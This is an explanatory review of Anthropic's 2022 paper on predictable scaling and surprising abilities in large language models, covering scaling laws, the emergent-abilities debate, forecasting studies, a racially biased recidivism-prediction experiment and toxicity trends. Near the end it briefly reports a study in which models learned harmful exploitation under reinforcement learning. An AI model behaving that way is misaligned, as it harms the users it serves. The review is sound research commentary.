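# "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (Ganguli et al., 2022)

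## The central claim and the evidence for it

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) examines what people can and cannot predict about large AI models. Deep Ganguli, Danny Hernandez and 28 colleagues at Anthropic, a company that develops such models, wrote it. A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material after training on a very large collection of examples. The paper deals mostly with language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known generative model at the time.

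"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" argues that the average performance of these models improves predictably as developers spend more on training, but that their specific abilities, the uses people find for them and the outputs they produce are all hard to foresee. The predictable improvement gives companies a reason to build ever larger models, even though it is hard to know what will happen once the models are in use.

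Anthropic released the paper and a policy memo on 15 February 2022. A revised version followed in June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The framing changed little. Ganguli and colleagues added funders to their intended audience of policymakers, technologists and academics. They also replaced "unusual combination" with "paradoxical combination", which is arguably worse, since they go on to explain why the two properties do not conflict.

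"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" says that other researchers had already presented, explicitly or implicitly, each of its individual points about scaling, open-endedness and the spread of large models. Its stated contribution is the complete picture and its implications. The two new experiments, on predicting criminal reoffending and on toxic text, serve as illustrations, so the paper should be judged as an argument built on other people's measurements.

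### Loss and scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 3.0 if that probability was 5%, about 0.1 if it was 90%, and zero if it was 100%. The model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text, and lower is better. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count is the usual measure of its size (6B means six billion).

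A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. The one behind the 2022 paper comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, work done mainly at OpenAI. Five of its ten authors later signed the Anthropic paper. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, when neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

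L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c of about 8.8 × 10^13

The constant N_c depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent matters more. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, and doubling N multiplies it by 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with one billion parameters and 1.99 for one with ten billion, which is an extrapolation beyond their largest model. Each further 16% reduction in loss requires another tenfold increase in parameters.

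Kaplan and colleagues found similar power laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Some trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. On logarithmic axes, the points for each law lie very close to a straight line. This is the strongest evidence in the Anthropic paper, and later work has not overturned the basic finding that loss falls smoothly with scale.

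The details are now out of date, though. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that scaling laws can accurately predict the correct proportions of model size, data and computation. One month after their first version, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that the accepted proportions were wrong. For ten times the computation, the 2020 advice was to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a bit over three times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70B parameters, a quarter of the size of DeepMind's Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text with the same computation, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues also added a constant to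 the formula for the loss, to represent the level that no model can get below because text is never perfectly predictable.

Later work gives mixed support to the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of data per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, re-ran the fits under three ways of counting parameters and found that the rule held. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the best ratio falls as computation grows, whereas the Chinchilla formula keeps it nearly constant. Developers often deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheap to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

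This weakens the claim that developers had already learned the right training recipe from the scaling laws, but not the claim that loss is predictable for a given recipe. The June version of the Anthropic paper kept the sentence making the first claim unchanged.

### The four features

Ganguli and colleagues break their thesis into four features of large generative models:

- Smooth general capability scaling: loss falls predictably with scale, and lower loss goes along, on average, with better results on many tasks.
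- Abrupt specific capability scaling: performance on one particular task can rise suddenly as models grow.
- Open-ended inputs: a model accepts almost any text on any subject, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to type the right thing.
- Open-ended outputs: even with the model, the topic and the input fixed, what comes out varies and is hard to control.

Smooth general capability scaling combines two claims, one much stronger than the other. Loss falls with scale according to a measured law with a formula. The claim that lower loss brings better task performance describes only a tendency, with no formula, and the paper's wording of it varies. In the introduction, loss correlates "loosely" with performance on many tasks, and a few pages later it correlates "well on average". The conclusion states that "model capabilities scale" predictably with the resources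 spent on training, without mentioning loss in that sentence. Someone who reads only the conclusion will think the paper established more than it did.

Ganguli et al. include a footnote that deserves more prominence. They write that smooth general scaling does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task. Nor does it imply that the tasks people usually measure are the only important ones, and they call the existence of unmeasured tasks part of their thesis. An investor can therefore use the scaling law to predict what loss a model will reach with a bigger budget, but not whether the model will be able to add, write working code, or help with something dangerous.

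### Three examples of abruptness

For abrupt scaling the authors took three published results and redrew the curves.

Arithmetic is the clearest example of an ability that appears abruptly as models grow. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, trained eight models of increasing size and tested them on questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?". Each prompt included fifty worked examples, a method called few-shot prompting that requires no further training. On three-digit addition, every model below 6B parameters scored under 1%, the 13B model scored 8%, and the 175B model scored 80%. Ganguli and colleagues describe the result as a hockey stick, because the ability is almost absent across several orders of magnitude of scale and then rises sharply.

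However, OpenAI trained no model between 13B and 175B, a more than thirteenfold gap, so we can't tell from the data whether the score jumped at some particular size in that interval or climbed steadily through it. Two-digit addition also improved sharply at a smaller size, from 12% at 6.7B to 56% at 13B. Someone who had only the models up to 13B would have seen a large improvement on the easier task and the start of one on the harder task.

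The second example is Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%. Gopher models under 6B parameters scored below 30%. The full 280B model, more than 46 times the size, scored 60%, and *Predictability and Surprise* gives no score in between. The original report, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), shows that the gain was broad. The largest model beat the smaller ones in 55 of the 57 subjects, usually by a wide margin, but scale seemed to hurt in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. Chinchilla soon scored 67.5% on the same test with only 70B parameters. The score therefore depends on more than parameter count, and the size at which the ability appears depends on how much text the models have seen.

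The last example is a set of Google language models that write short computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68B to 138B parameters, after very small increases over the previous two orders of magnitude in model size. The two sizes are close together this time, which strengthens the example, but the increase is modest.

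The program synthesis result also looks different in the original paper, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), where Google researchers drew 80 attempts at each problem and scored them in two ways. Ganguli and colleagues plotted the share of all attempts that worked, which the Google team had found to be the less predictable measure. The other measure, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, reaching about 60% for the largest model. The same programs from the same models thus yield a bend or a straight line depending on how they are scored. After Wei and colleagues named such jumps "emergent abilities" later in 2022, the main dispute became whether abrupt jumps in general depend on the scoring method.

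### How a jump can hide in a smooth average

If the jumps are real, they must be reconciled with a loss curve that barely deviates from a straight line. Ganguli et al. argue that "any specific task is a tiny slice of a model's output probability distribution", so it can change quickly while the whole distribution changes slowly. They compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

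A hypothetical case shows how little one task can affect total loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 in the test text is the answer to an addition problem. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 5%, for a loss of 3.0 on those tokens. A larger model has learned to add and gives it 90%, for a loss of 0.1. Performance on addition goes from nearly useless to nearly reliable, but total loss is an average over all tokens, so it falls by only 2.9 divided by 100,000, or 0.000029. By the 2020 formula, going from one billion parameters to ten billion lowers the loss by about 0.38. It would take about 13,000 such jumps to produce that drop, so no single jump would be visible on the loss curve.

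Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this intuition into a theory. They assume that models learn discrete skills, each either learned or not, and learn the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that the share of tokens needing the kth skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), so a few skills are common and a great many are rare. A model that has learned the first n skills has extra loss on every token that needs a later one, and the shares of those tokens add up to a total proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the loss above its floor falls smoothly as N^−α even though individual skills appear in jumps.

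They then built a toy problem with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency and trained small networks on it. The results matched the theory. Each subtask went from unlearned to learned around its own scale, and the mean loss fell as a power law.

The results for real language are messier. Michaud and colleagues also measured the loss on about ten million individual tokens for the Pythia models, a public family ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. After they excluded the largest model, which broke the trend, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 2020 figure. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but most tokens improved at several sizes. The theory can account for these if each draws on many small skills at once, but they may instead be a sign that much learning is gradual.

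The overall loss curve can also hide sudden drops within a single training run. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found such drops by splitting the training loss by example and by direction of change in the parameters. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, their method identified when the model learned to carry a digit, which grouping the ordinary loss curves did not reveal. Because the study follows one model over time rather than comparing models of increasing size, it supports the averaging argument only by analogy.

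The "tiny slice" argument works well for a narrow task like addition, but it doesn't explain the jump on a broad exam like MMLU. Jumps disappear into an average only if they happen at different scales, and MMLU jumped even though it is itself an average over 57 subjects. Perhaps most of the subjects depend on some shared ability, such as handling the multiple-choice format. Or perhaps they improved at quite different sizes between 6B and 280B parameters, and only look simultaneous because the quoted scores include no models between those sizes.

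A jump in a score can also come from gradual changes inside the model, so it does not necessarily mean that something inside changed suddenly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which many components developed gradually and each added a little, but their combined effect was a sharp transition. Sudden changes in individual components can also add up to a smooth overall trend.

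This evidence establishes that jumps are possible, but Ganguli and colleagues concede that "it is not clear when or why this happens." The three examples were picked because they contain jumps, so they can't show how common jumps are. On that question, Ganguli and colleagues offer only their own experience, which is that abrupt jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are "not especially rare".

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

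The paper's thesis is that specific "capabilities, inputs, and outputs can't be predicted ahead of time". The word "predicted" covers three different problems here, and they need different remedies.

A capability can be unpredictable because results from smaller models do not extrapolate to larger ones. In the addition example, the smaller models all scored under 1%, which gave little indication that a larger one would score 80%. Better forecasting methods might help, such as using a more sensitive measure or testing more model sizes in between.

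A model can also have a capability that goes unnoticed because nobody has tested for it. In the GPT-3 results, the 175B model got 34% of three-digit additions right with no worked examples in its input and 80% with fifty. A developer who had tested it only without examples would have badly underrated it, and the error would not have come from extrapolating a scaling curve. Unpredictable "inputs" are part of the same problem, because developers can't foresee what millions of users will type. More testing helps, but it can't cover every possible input.

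Finally, the output can vary even when the input stays the same, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. In the Google programming experiments, many of the problems that the models solved were solved in only one or two of 80 attempts. Somebody who asked once would probably have concluded that the model could not do it. Repeating the same prompt many times gives a rate of success or failure, which may be quite stable even though individual answers vary.

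Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Even if developers could forecast every sudden jump in performance, they would still release models with abilities that nobody had looked for. A company that tested its finished model exhaustively would still not know what a model ten times larger could do.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* treats abruptness and unpredictability together when it says that performance can "emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". Abruptness describes the shape of a curve, while whether a change was predicted depends on what people expected beforehand, so either can occur without the other. A sharp rise may be foreseeable from a related quantity. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), by Henighan, Kaplan and others who later joined the Anthropic paper, examined arithmetic in OpenAI's models and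 found that the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size, even as the models' visible behaviour passed through distinct phases. A smooth rise can also surprise people. In the Anthropic paper's own experiment, the toxicity of generated text climbs steadily with model size, and the paper counts toxicity among the harms that make these models hard to manage.

To show that a jump was unpredicted, one would want a forecast that was made before the large model was trained and turned out to be wrong. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" presents no such forecast for addition or program-writing, only curves drawn after the fact. It also does not mention that a forecast existed for MMLU, and that the Gopher team reported their model scored higher on the test than human forecasters had expected. Those forecasters, though, were predicting how fast the whole field would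 progress, not extrapolating from the scores of smaller Gopher models.

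## Are the jumps real, and can they be forecast?

Four months after the Anthropic paper, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and researchers have debated abrupt jumps under the name "emergent abilities" since. The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. When scores are plotted against model size, they stay close to chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. The introduction cites Ganguli and colleagues for the claim that nobody can predict performance on some tasks.

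Wei and colleagues survey and define a single phenomenon, whereas Ganguli and colleagues also cover uses that nobody has tested and argue about policy. The main table in Wei and colleagues' paper lists more than twenty emergent abilities with the model size at which each first appeared. Three-digit addition and subtraction appear in GPT-3 at 13B parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175B. Writing out the steps of a mathematical word problem starts to help Google's LaMDA model at 68B. The Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, needed the 540B version of PaLM, another Google model.

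The bar for inclusion is low. GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters met it with 8% accuracy on three-digit addition. The model size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 tests from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200, LaMDA at 137B and GPT-3 at 175B did about as well as guessing, while a 62B version of PaLM did better with less training computation.

Word in Context is the closest example in either paper to a failed prediction. GPT-3 scored at chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. They suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM beat chance without this change, simply by being larger. The GPT-3 developers had not made a numerical forecast, but they were well informed and still misjudged what would improve a score that had stayed flat as models grew.

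### The scoring objection

The main objection came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They quote Ganguli and colleagues on abilities emerging "unpredictably and abruptly", alongside Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities, and challenge both. They argue that the models improve steadily and that the jump comes from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score.

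Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. The loss on a token is −ln p, so if loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly. An exact-match metric gives credit only when every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of that is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy = p^L

A gentler metric counts the wrong tokens, and their expected number is L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

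| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Accuracy on whole answers (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row adds 0.2 to p. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by exactly one each time, but accuracy rises by about 3, then 14, then 42 percentage points. A plot of accuracy alone would look nearly flat and then climb steeply, even though p rises in equal steps. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real answers, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

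Small test sets and wide gaps between model sizes can make the bend look sharper than it is. A model that gets 0.2% of answers right will usually score zero on 100 questions, so low success rates can go undetected on a small test. And if developers have trained few large models, there are no measurements on the steep part of the curve, as in the GPT-3 addition example between 13B and 175B parameters.

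The addition jump also shrinks under the formula. If we roughly treat each sum as three digits that the model gets right or wrong independently, scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 22%, about 43% and about 93%. That is still a large improvement, but it looks less abrupt.

### What the tests covered

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When they scored the outputs by exact match, accuracy on longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated more test questions and found that every model scored above chance even by exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

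OpenAI's public interface offered only four sizes at the time: 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, a gap about twice as wide as the one in the original data. The rescored curve looks smooth, but it has no measurements in the range where the jump is supposed to happen.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined jumps that others had claimed on BIG-Bench. They argue that jumps should appear under any reasonable metric if they are a property of the model and task. The claimed jumps involved only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, and over 92% occurred under just two: exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the model ranks the correct option highest and nothing otherwise. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, because if most do, most jumps will appear under them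 whatever the cause. Some claimed jumps may also reflect selection, since a search through at least 220 tasks, some 40 metrics and about ten model families would probably turn up a few by chance.

Schaeffer et al. (2023) had access to LaMDA's outputs, so they could rescore them with a different metric. For tasks with a jump under multiple-choice grade, they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities the model gives to the options. The jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose in small image-processing networks. One set of networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff. The choice of metric alone can therefore produce a jump, though this doesn't establish that it did so in any particular language model.

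Schaeffer and colleagues retested only one of the Anthropic paper's three examples, arithmetic, and they used different sums. They could not rescore Gopher's jump on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, because the model was private. Instead, they imitated the curve with small networks that classified handwritten characters and got credit only if they classified several in a row correctly. They did not retest program-writing, although Google's researchers had already found a straighter line there by changing the scoring method.

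In a preprint dated May 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version they weakened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", and the experiments support the weaker wording. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, quotes Schaeffer making a stronger claim, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

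### Smooth curves are not forecasts

Wei and colleagues already knew about the smooth curves. For six BIG-Bench tasks with jumps, they had found that the loss on the correct answer improved among small models whose scores were still flat. They had also warned that scoring by exact match could make steady progress look like a jump. But they considered this an incomplete explanation at best, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. They wrote that the loss curves didn't explain why the scores jumped or let anyone predict the scale at which it would happen.

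Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the scoring metric can produce jumps in classification. The probability a model gives the right option can rise from 20% to 30% without earning any credit, then earn full credit as soon as it passes the probability of the leading wrong option. This explains a jump on one question, but the metric alone doesn't explain why a model would start getting many exam questions right at about the same size. So their account is stronger for arithmetic than for MMLU.

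The harsh metrics are often the ones people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a nearly correct program may not run. For somebody who relies on five-token answers, a rise in accuracy from 3% to 59% is a real change, even if p rose gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they know of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds.

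The objection is weakest on whether the jumps can be predicted. In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei maintained that emergence is hard to predict by extrapolating the curves of smaller models. The *Mirage* experiments do not show otherwise. They test predictions about how curves should look under different metrics, but none uses the small GPT-3 models to forecast the score of the 175B one.

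Forecasting with p^L would require estimating p in small models, extrapolating it to the large one, and raising the result to the power L. The last step magnifies small errors. With five-token answers, an extrapolated p of 0.85 gives a forecast of 44%, but the model will score 77% if p turns out to be 0.95. The forecaster also has to choose the smooth measure before seeing the outcome. Loss may fall just as smoothly on tasks where accuracy never jumps, so a smooth curve may be little help in predicting whether or when a jump will come. A fair test would give someone full access to the smaller models, hide the large model's scores, and ask for a numerical prediction of them.

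The scoring objection therefore does much more damage to "abruptly" than to "unpredictably".

### Attempts to forecast from smaller models

Researchers now understand fairly well part of why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation of a score step by step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts from the log-probability a model gives the right answer, which tracks training computation closely. On a science exam called ARC Challenge, the correlation between the two exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the next step, which compares the right answer with the wrong options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only 40% of questions. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship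 further.

Forecasting a multiple-choice score requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4%, but also raises a tempting wrong option from 1% to 5%. The probability of the right option, which scales predictably, has improved, but the model now gets the question wrong. Switching to the Brier score did not make performance predictable. This qualifies the earlier LaMDA result, because a metric can smooth away a jump and still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues diagnosed the problem but did not forecast the score of a larger model.

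Forecasts of task performance often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict task performance from loss. Only 18 of them (39%) improved along a smooth, predictable curve. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to use, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Sudden jumps were only one of these five irregular patterns, so the study doesn't show that most tasks jump.

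The pattern for a given task also depended on the set-up. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean scaling law in another's. The groups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training collections looked better. These findings are compatible with the claim by Ganguli and colleagues that lower loss goes with better results on average, but a developer who cares about one particular task can't assume that a scaling law exists for it. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better techniques might help.

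Several groups have since tried such techniques. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have the model read a worked solution instead of writing its own. At each token, they record measures such as whether the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next steps of a solution it is given, so these measures change while accuracy stays near chance.

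They applied this to OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. Using snapshots from the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from computation. But the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, where the prediction from computation was almost exact. More importantly, Patel and colleagues forecast the same model later in its training, so it remains unclear whether the method can predict how a larger model will perform.

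Even loss is harder to forecast from small models than the straight lines in the original scaling-law papers suggest. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models of up to 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256, because small models are far more sensitive to their settings than large ones. The paper relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, have the same abilities. That finding helps a developer who is catching up to a loss that another model has already reached, but the first developer to reach a new loss has no other model to compare with.

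The study that comes closest to forecasting a jump is van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a test easier by degrees, until even small models score above zero. A hint may be the opening of a worked solution, a solution with some words hidden, or the influence of a stronger model on each choice of token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help acts much like extra training computation. They can therefore fit one formula to both:

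accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of training computation (or of model size), H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A and B are the upper and lower ends of the S, and F is a floor. The floor lets accuracy stay flat for a while before it rises sharply, so the formula can represent a jump. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

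In their main trial, van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi, an open family of models built to a single recipe, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted their forecast to models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations, which solved no more than about 2% of the problems without help. For a model trained with a thousand times as much computation, the forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the small models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the target's computation reduced the error only to 12 points.

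Across several model families and three tests, hinting cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method can be far off when the only scores available are near zero. For example, it used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict that the 32B version would score almost 100% on a mathematics competition, but the 32B version scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

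This is good evidence that a flat curve can contain enough information to predict a later rise, which the 2022 papers gave little reason to expect. But the large models already existed, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the form of their equation after examining results from whole model families. They have not yet forecast the performance of a model before it was trained. The Delphi result also relied on several training runs at most of the smaller sizes. With one run at each size, the average error over all the Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety tests. The method also needs a verified worked solution to every problem, so it can only forecast an ability that somebody has already thought to test.

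## Abilities and outputs that nobody foresaw

Forecasting does not help with abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues treat these as a separate source of surprise. For example, the game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss any topic. Customers can further widen the range of things a model can do by fine-tuning it, or training it a little more on their own data.

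### Predicting who will reoffend

Ganguli and colleagues wanted to show how a harmful ability could go unnoticed, so they tested language models on predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, a task nobody had built them for. They chose this task because the harm would be obvious. They write that language models should not be used for it, and they agree with critics who think no form of machine learning should be.

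The data came from ProPublica, a news organisation that had compiled records on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Each record includes whether the person reoffended and a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years. COMPAS uses 137 facts about a defendant, not including race, though some of them may correlate with race. ProPublica had found the scores inaccurate and racially biased. Later researchers found similar errors and biases when people with little or no experience of criminal justice judged defendants from a short description.

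Ganguli and colleagues gave the same short descriptions to Anthropic's models. Each description included the defendant's sex, age, current charge, number of prior convictions and juvenile record, followed by the question of whether this person would commit another crime within two years. A second version added the defendant's race. The prompt also included 50 other randomly chosen defendants, with the correct answers, before the question. The researchers took the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as its prediction.

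Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52B parameters, was right 63% of the time whether or not the prompt mentioned race, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Neither figure is impressive, because 45.1% of defendants in ProPublica's two-year data reoffended, so a program that always answered "No" would be right about 55% of the time. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the reoffending rate, which should have been 36.2%. On the corrected data, always answering "No" would be right about 64% of the time, and the accuracy of COMPAS would hardly change. The language model's score might also shift a little, but its ability to do this task was weak at best.

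The racial gap was clearer. A false positive here is a person who was predicted to reoffend but did not. If the model treated Black and white defendants equally on this measure, the ratio of their false positive rates would be 1.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 45% | 24% | 1.92 |
| 52B model, race in the prompt | 30% | 12.6% | 2.21 |
| 52B model, race left out | not reported | not reported | 1.5 |

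The ratio of 2.21 in the second row doesn't match the rates given. Dividing 30 by 12.6 gives about 2.4, and rounding can't explain the difference. The rate for white defendants may be a misprint for 13.6%, which would give 2.21. Either way, the model's ratio is worse than that of COMPAS.

The ratio also doesn't show that, with race in the prompt, the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of both groups than COMPAS did. Since the model was slightly less accurate overall, it must have missed more of the people who went on to reoffend. It answered "Yes" less readily, but it did so wrongly disproportionately often for Black defendants.

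Ganguli and colleagues caution that no algorithm can satisfy all of the many proposed measures of fairness at once. They also note that such data contain measurement errors and biases, so results may not carry over to real courts, and that COMPAS is proprietary, which makes exact comparison difficult. Their appendix reports a second measure, the ratio of accuracy for Black and white defendants, which showed no clear trend with model size. Whether bias grew with scale therefore depends on the metric, much as the jumps in arithmetic did.

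Ganguli et al. suspect that the bias came partly from the 50 examples and partly from the text the models were trained on, but they don't report a run without the examples, which could separate the two. The model may already have associated certain descriptions with crime, or it may just have been good at picking up a pattern from 50 cases. The practical worry is much the same either way, because anyone with a few dozen labelled records could turn a general-purpose model into a crude risk-scoring tool without training it.

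### Toxic text

The other experiment measured toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 snippets of text from the internet, half of them toxic, and had models of various sizes respond to each snippet 25 times. An automatic detector scored the toxicity of every response from 0 to 1. They used a regression to separate the effect of model size from the effect of a toxic prompt, and found that toxicity rose smoothly with size.

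A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that a model is improving in other respects. A lower loss means the model is better at predicting text as people write it, and some of that text is toxic. It is harder to say how much the increase in toxicity matters, because Ganguli and colleagues did not know how human readers would perceive a difference of that size, and automatic detectors can be biased with respect to some minority groups.

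By 2022 it was hardly surprising that larger models were more toxic. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) had described "a noticeable trend suggesting a scaling law" between model size and toxicity. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), used a similar analysis and found that toxicity increased steadily with size, and the Gopher team saw a similar trend. A developer could have predicted that the next, larger model would be more toxic on average, but not which of its replies would be toxic.

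That prediction applies to models that have learned only to continue text. *A General Language Assistant* also tried two remedies: a prompt designed to improve the model's behaviour, and further training to make the model act as if that prompt were always there. Both made the model's responses to toxic prompts less toxic, with the bigger reductions at 12B parameters. Tests on small models alone would have underestimated both remedies.

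Later studies of models trained to be harmless have found no consistent link between size and toxicity. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) compared two such model families at sizes from 7B to 70B parameters. Toxicity fell and then rose with size in Llama 2-Chat, and the reverse happened in Tulu 2. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training on human preferences changed toxicity only slightly. Toxicity rose when models learned to imitate the answers people preferred, some of which were toxic, and fell when models learned from comparisons between better and worse answers.

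For harm more broadly, the effect of model size depends on the situation. *Code Red!* (2025) found that larger models gave fewer harmful responses to programming requests, but this may be because organisations that can afford to train very large models can also afford more safety work. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) studied 11 models in three reinforcement-learning environments, where models learn by trial and reward. In a therapy setting, larger models were less prone to harmful exploitation (a correlation of −0.84 with size). In two others, which involved advice on actions and political questions, they were more prone to it (0.81 and 0.72). The smooth curve in the 2022 paper is therefore a poor guide to how harmful a finished product will be, since the developer's training choices and the setting may matter more than the model's size.

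### Unnoticed abilities are not sudden ones

Ganguli and colleagues present the recidivism experiment as a case of "abrupt emergence", but their results don't fit that label. Accuracy climbed with model size, and they write that the false positive ratio "increases smoothly" from about 12B parameters. Toxicity also rose smoothly, and neither curve has the sudden jump seen in three-digit addition.

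The recidivism experiment does support the claim that the models could predict recidivism, with a racial bias, before anyone at Anthropic had checked. The evidence is still thin, though, because Ganguli and colleagues chose the task themselves and supplied a ready-made prompt and worked examples, rather than discovering the danger by accident. They think it likely that large models have many other undiscovered skills that are harmful or biased. One experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show how many there are.

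*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) provides more systematic evidence. Benchmarks normally include only one wording of each question. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from six benchmarks, kept the versions that other models judged equivalent to the original, and tested more than twenty models on them. On MMLU, the typical model answered 37% of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The share was 55% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 20–24% on tests of mathematics and software tool use.

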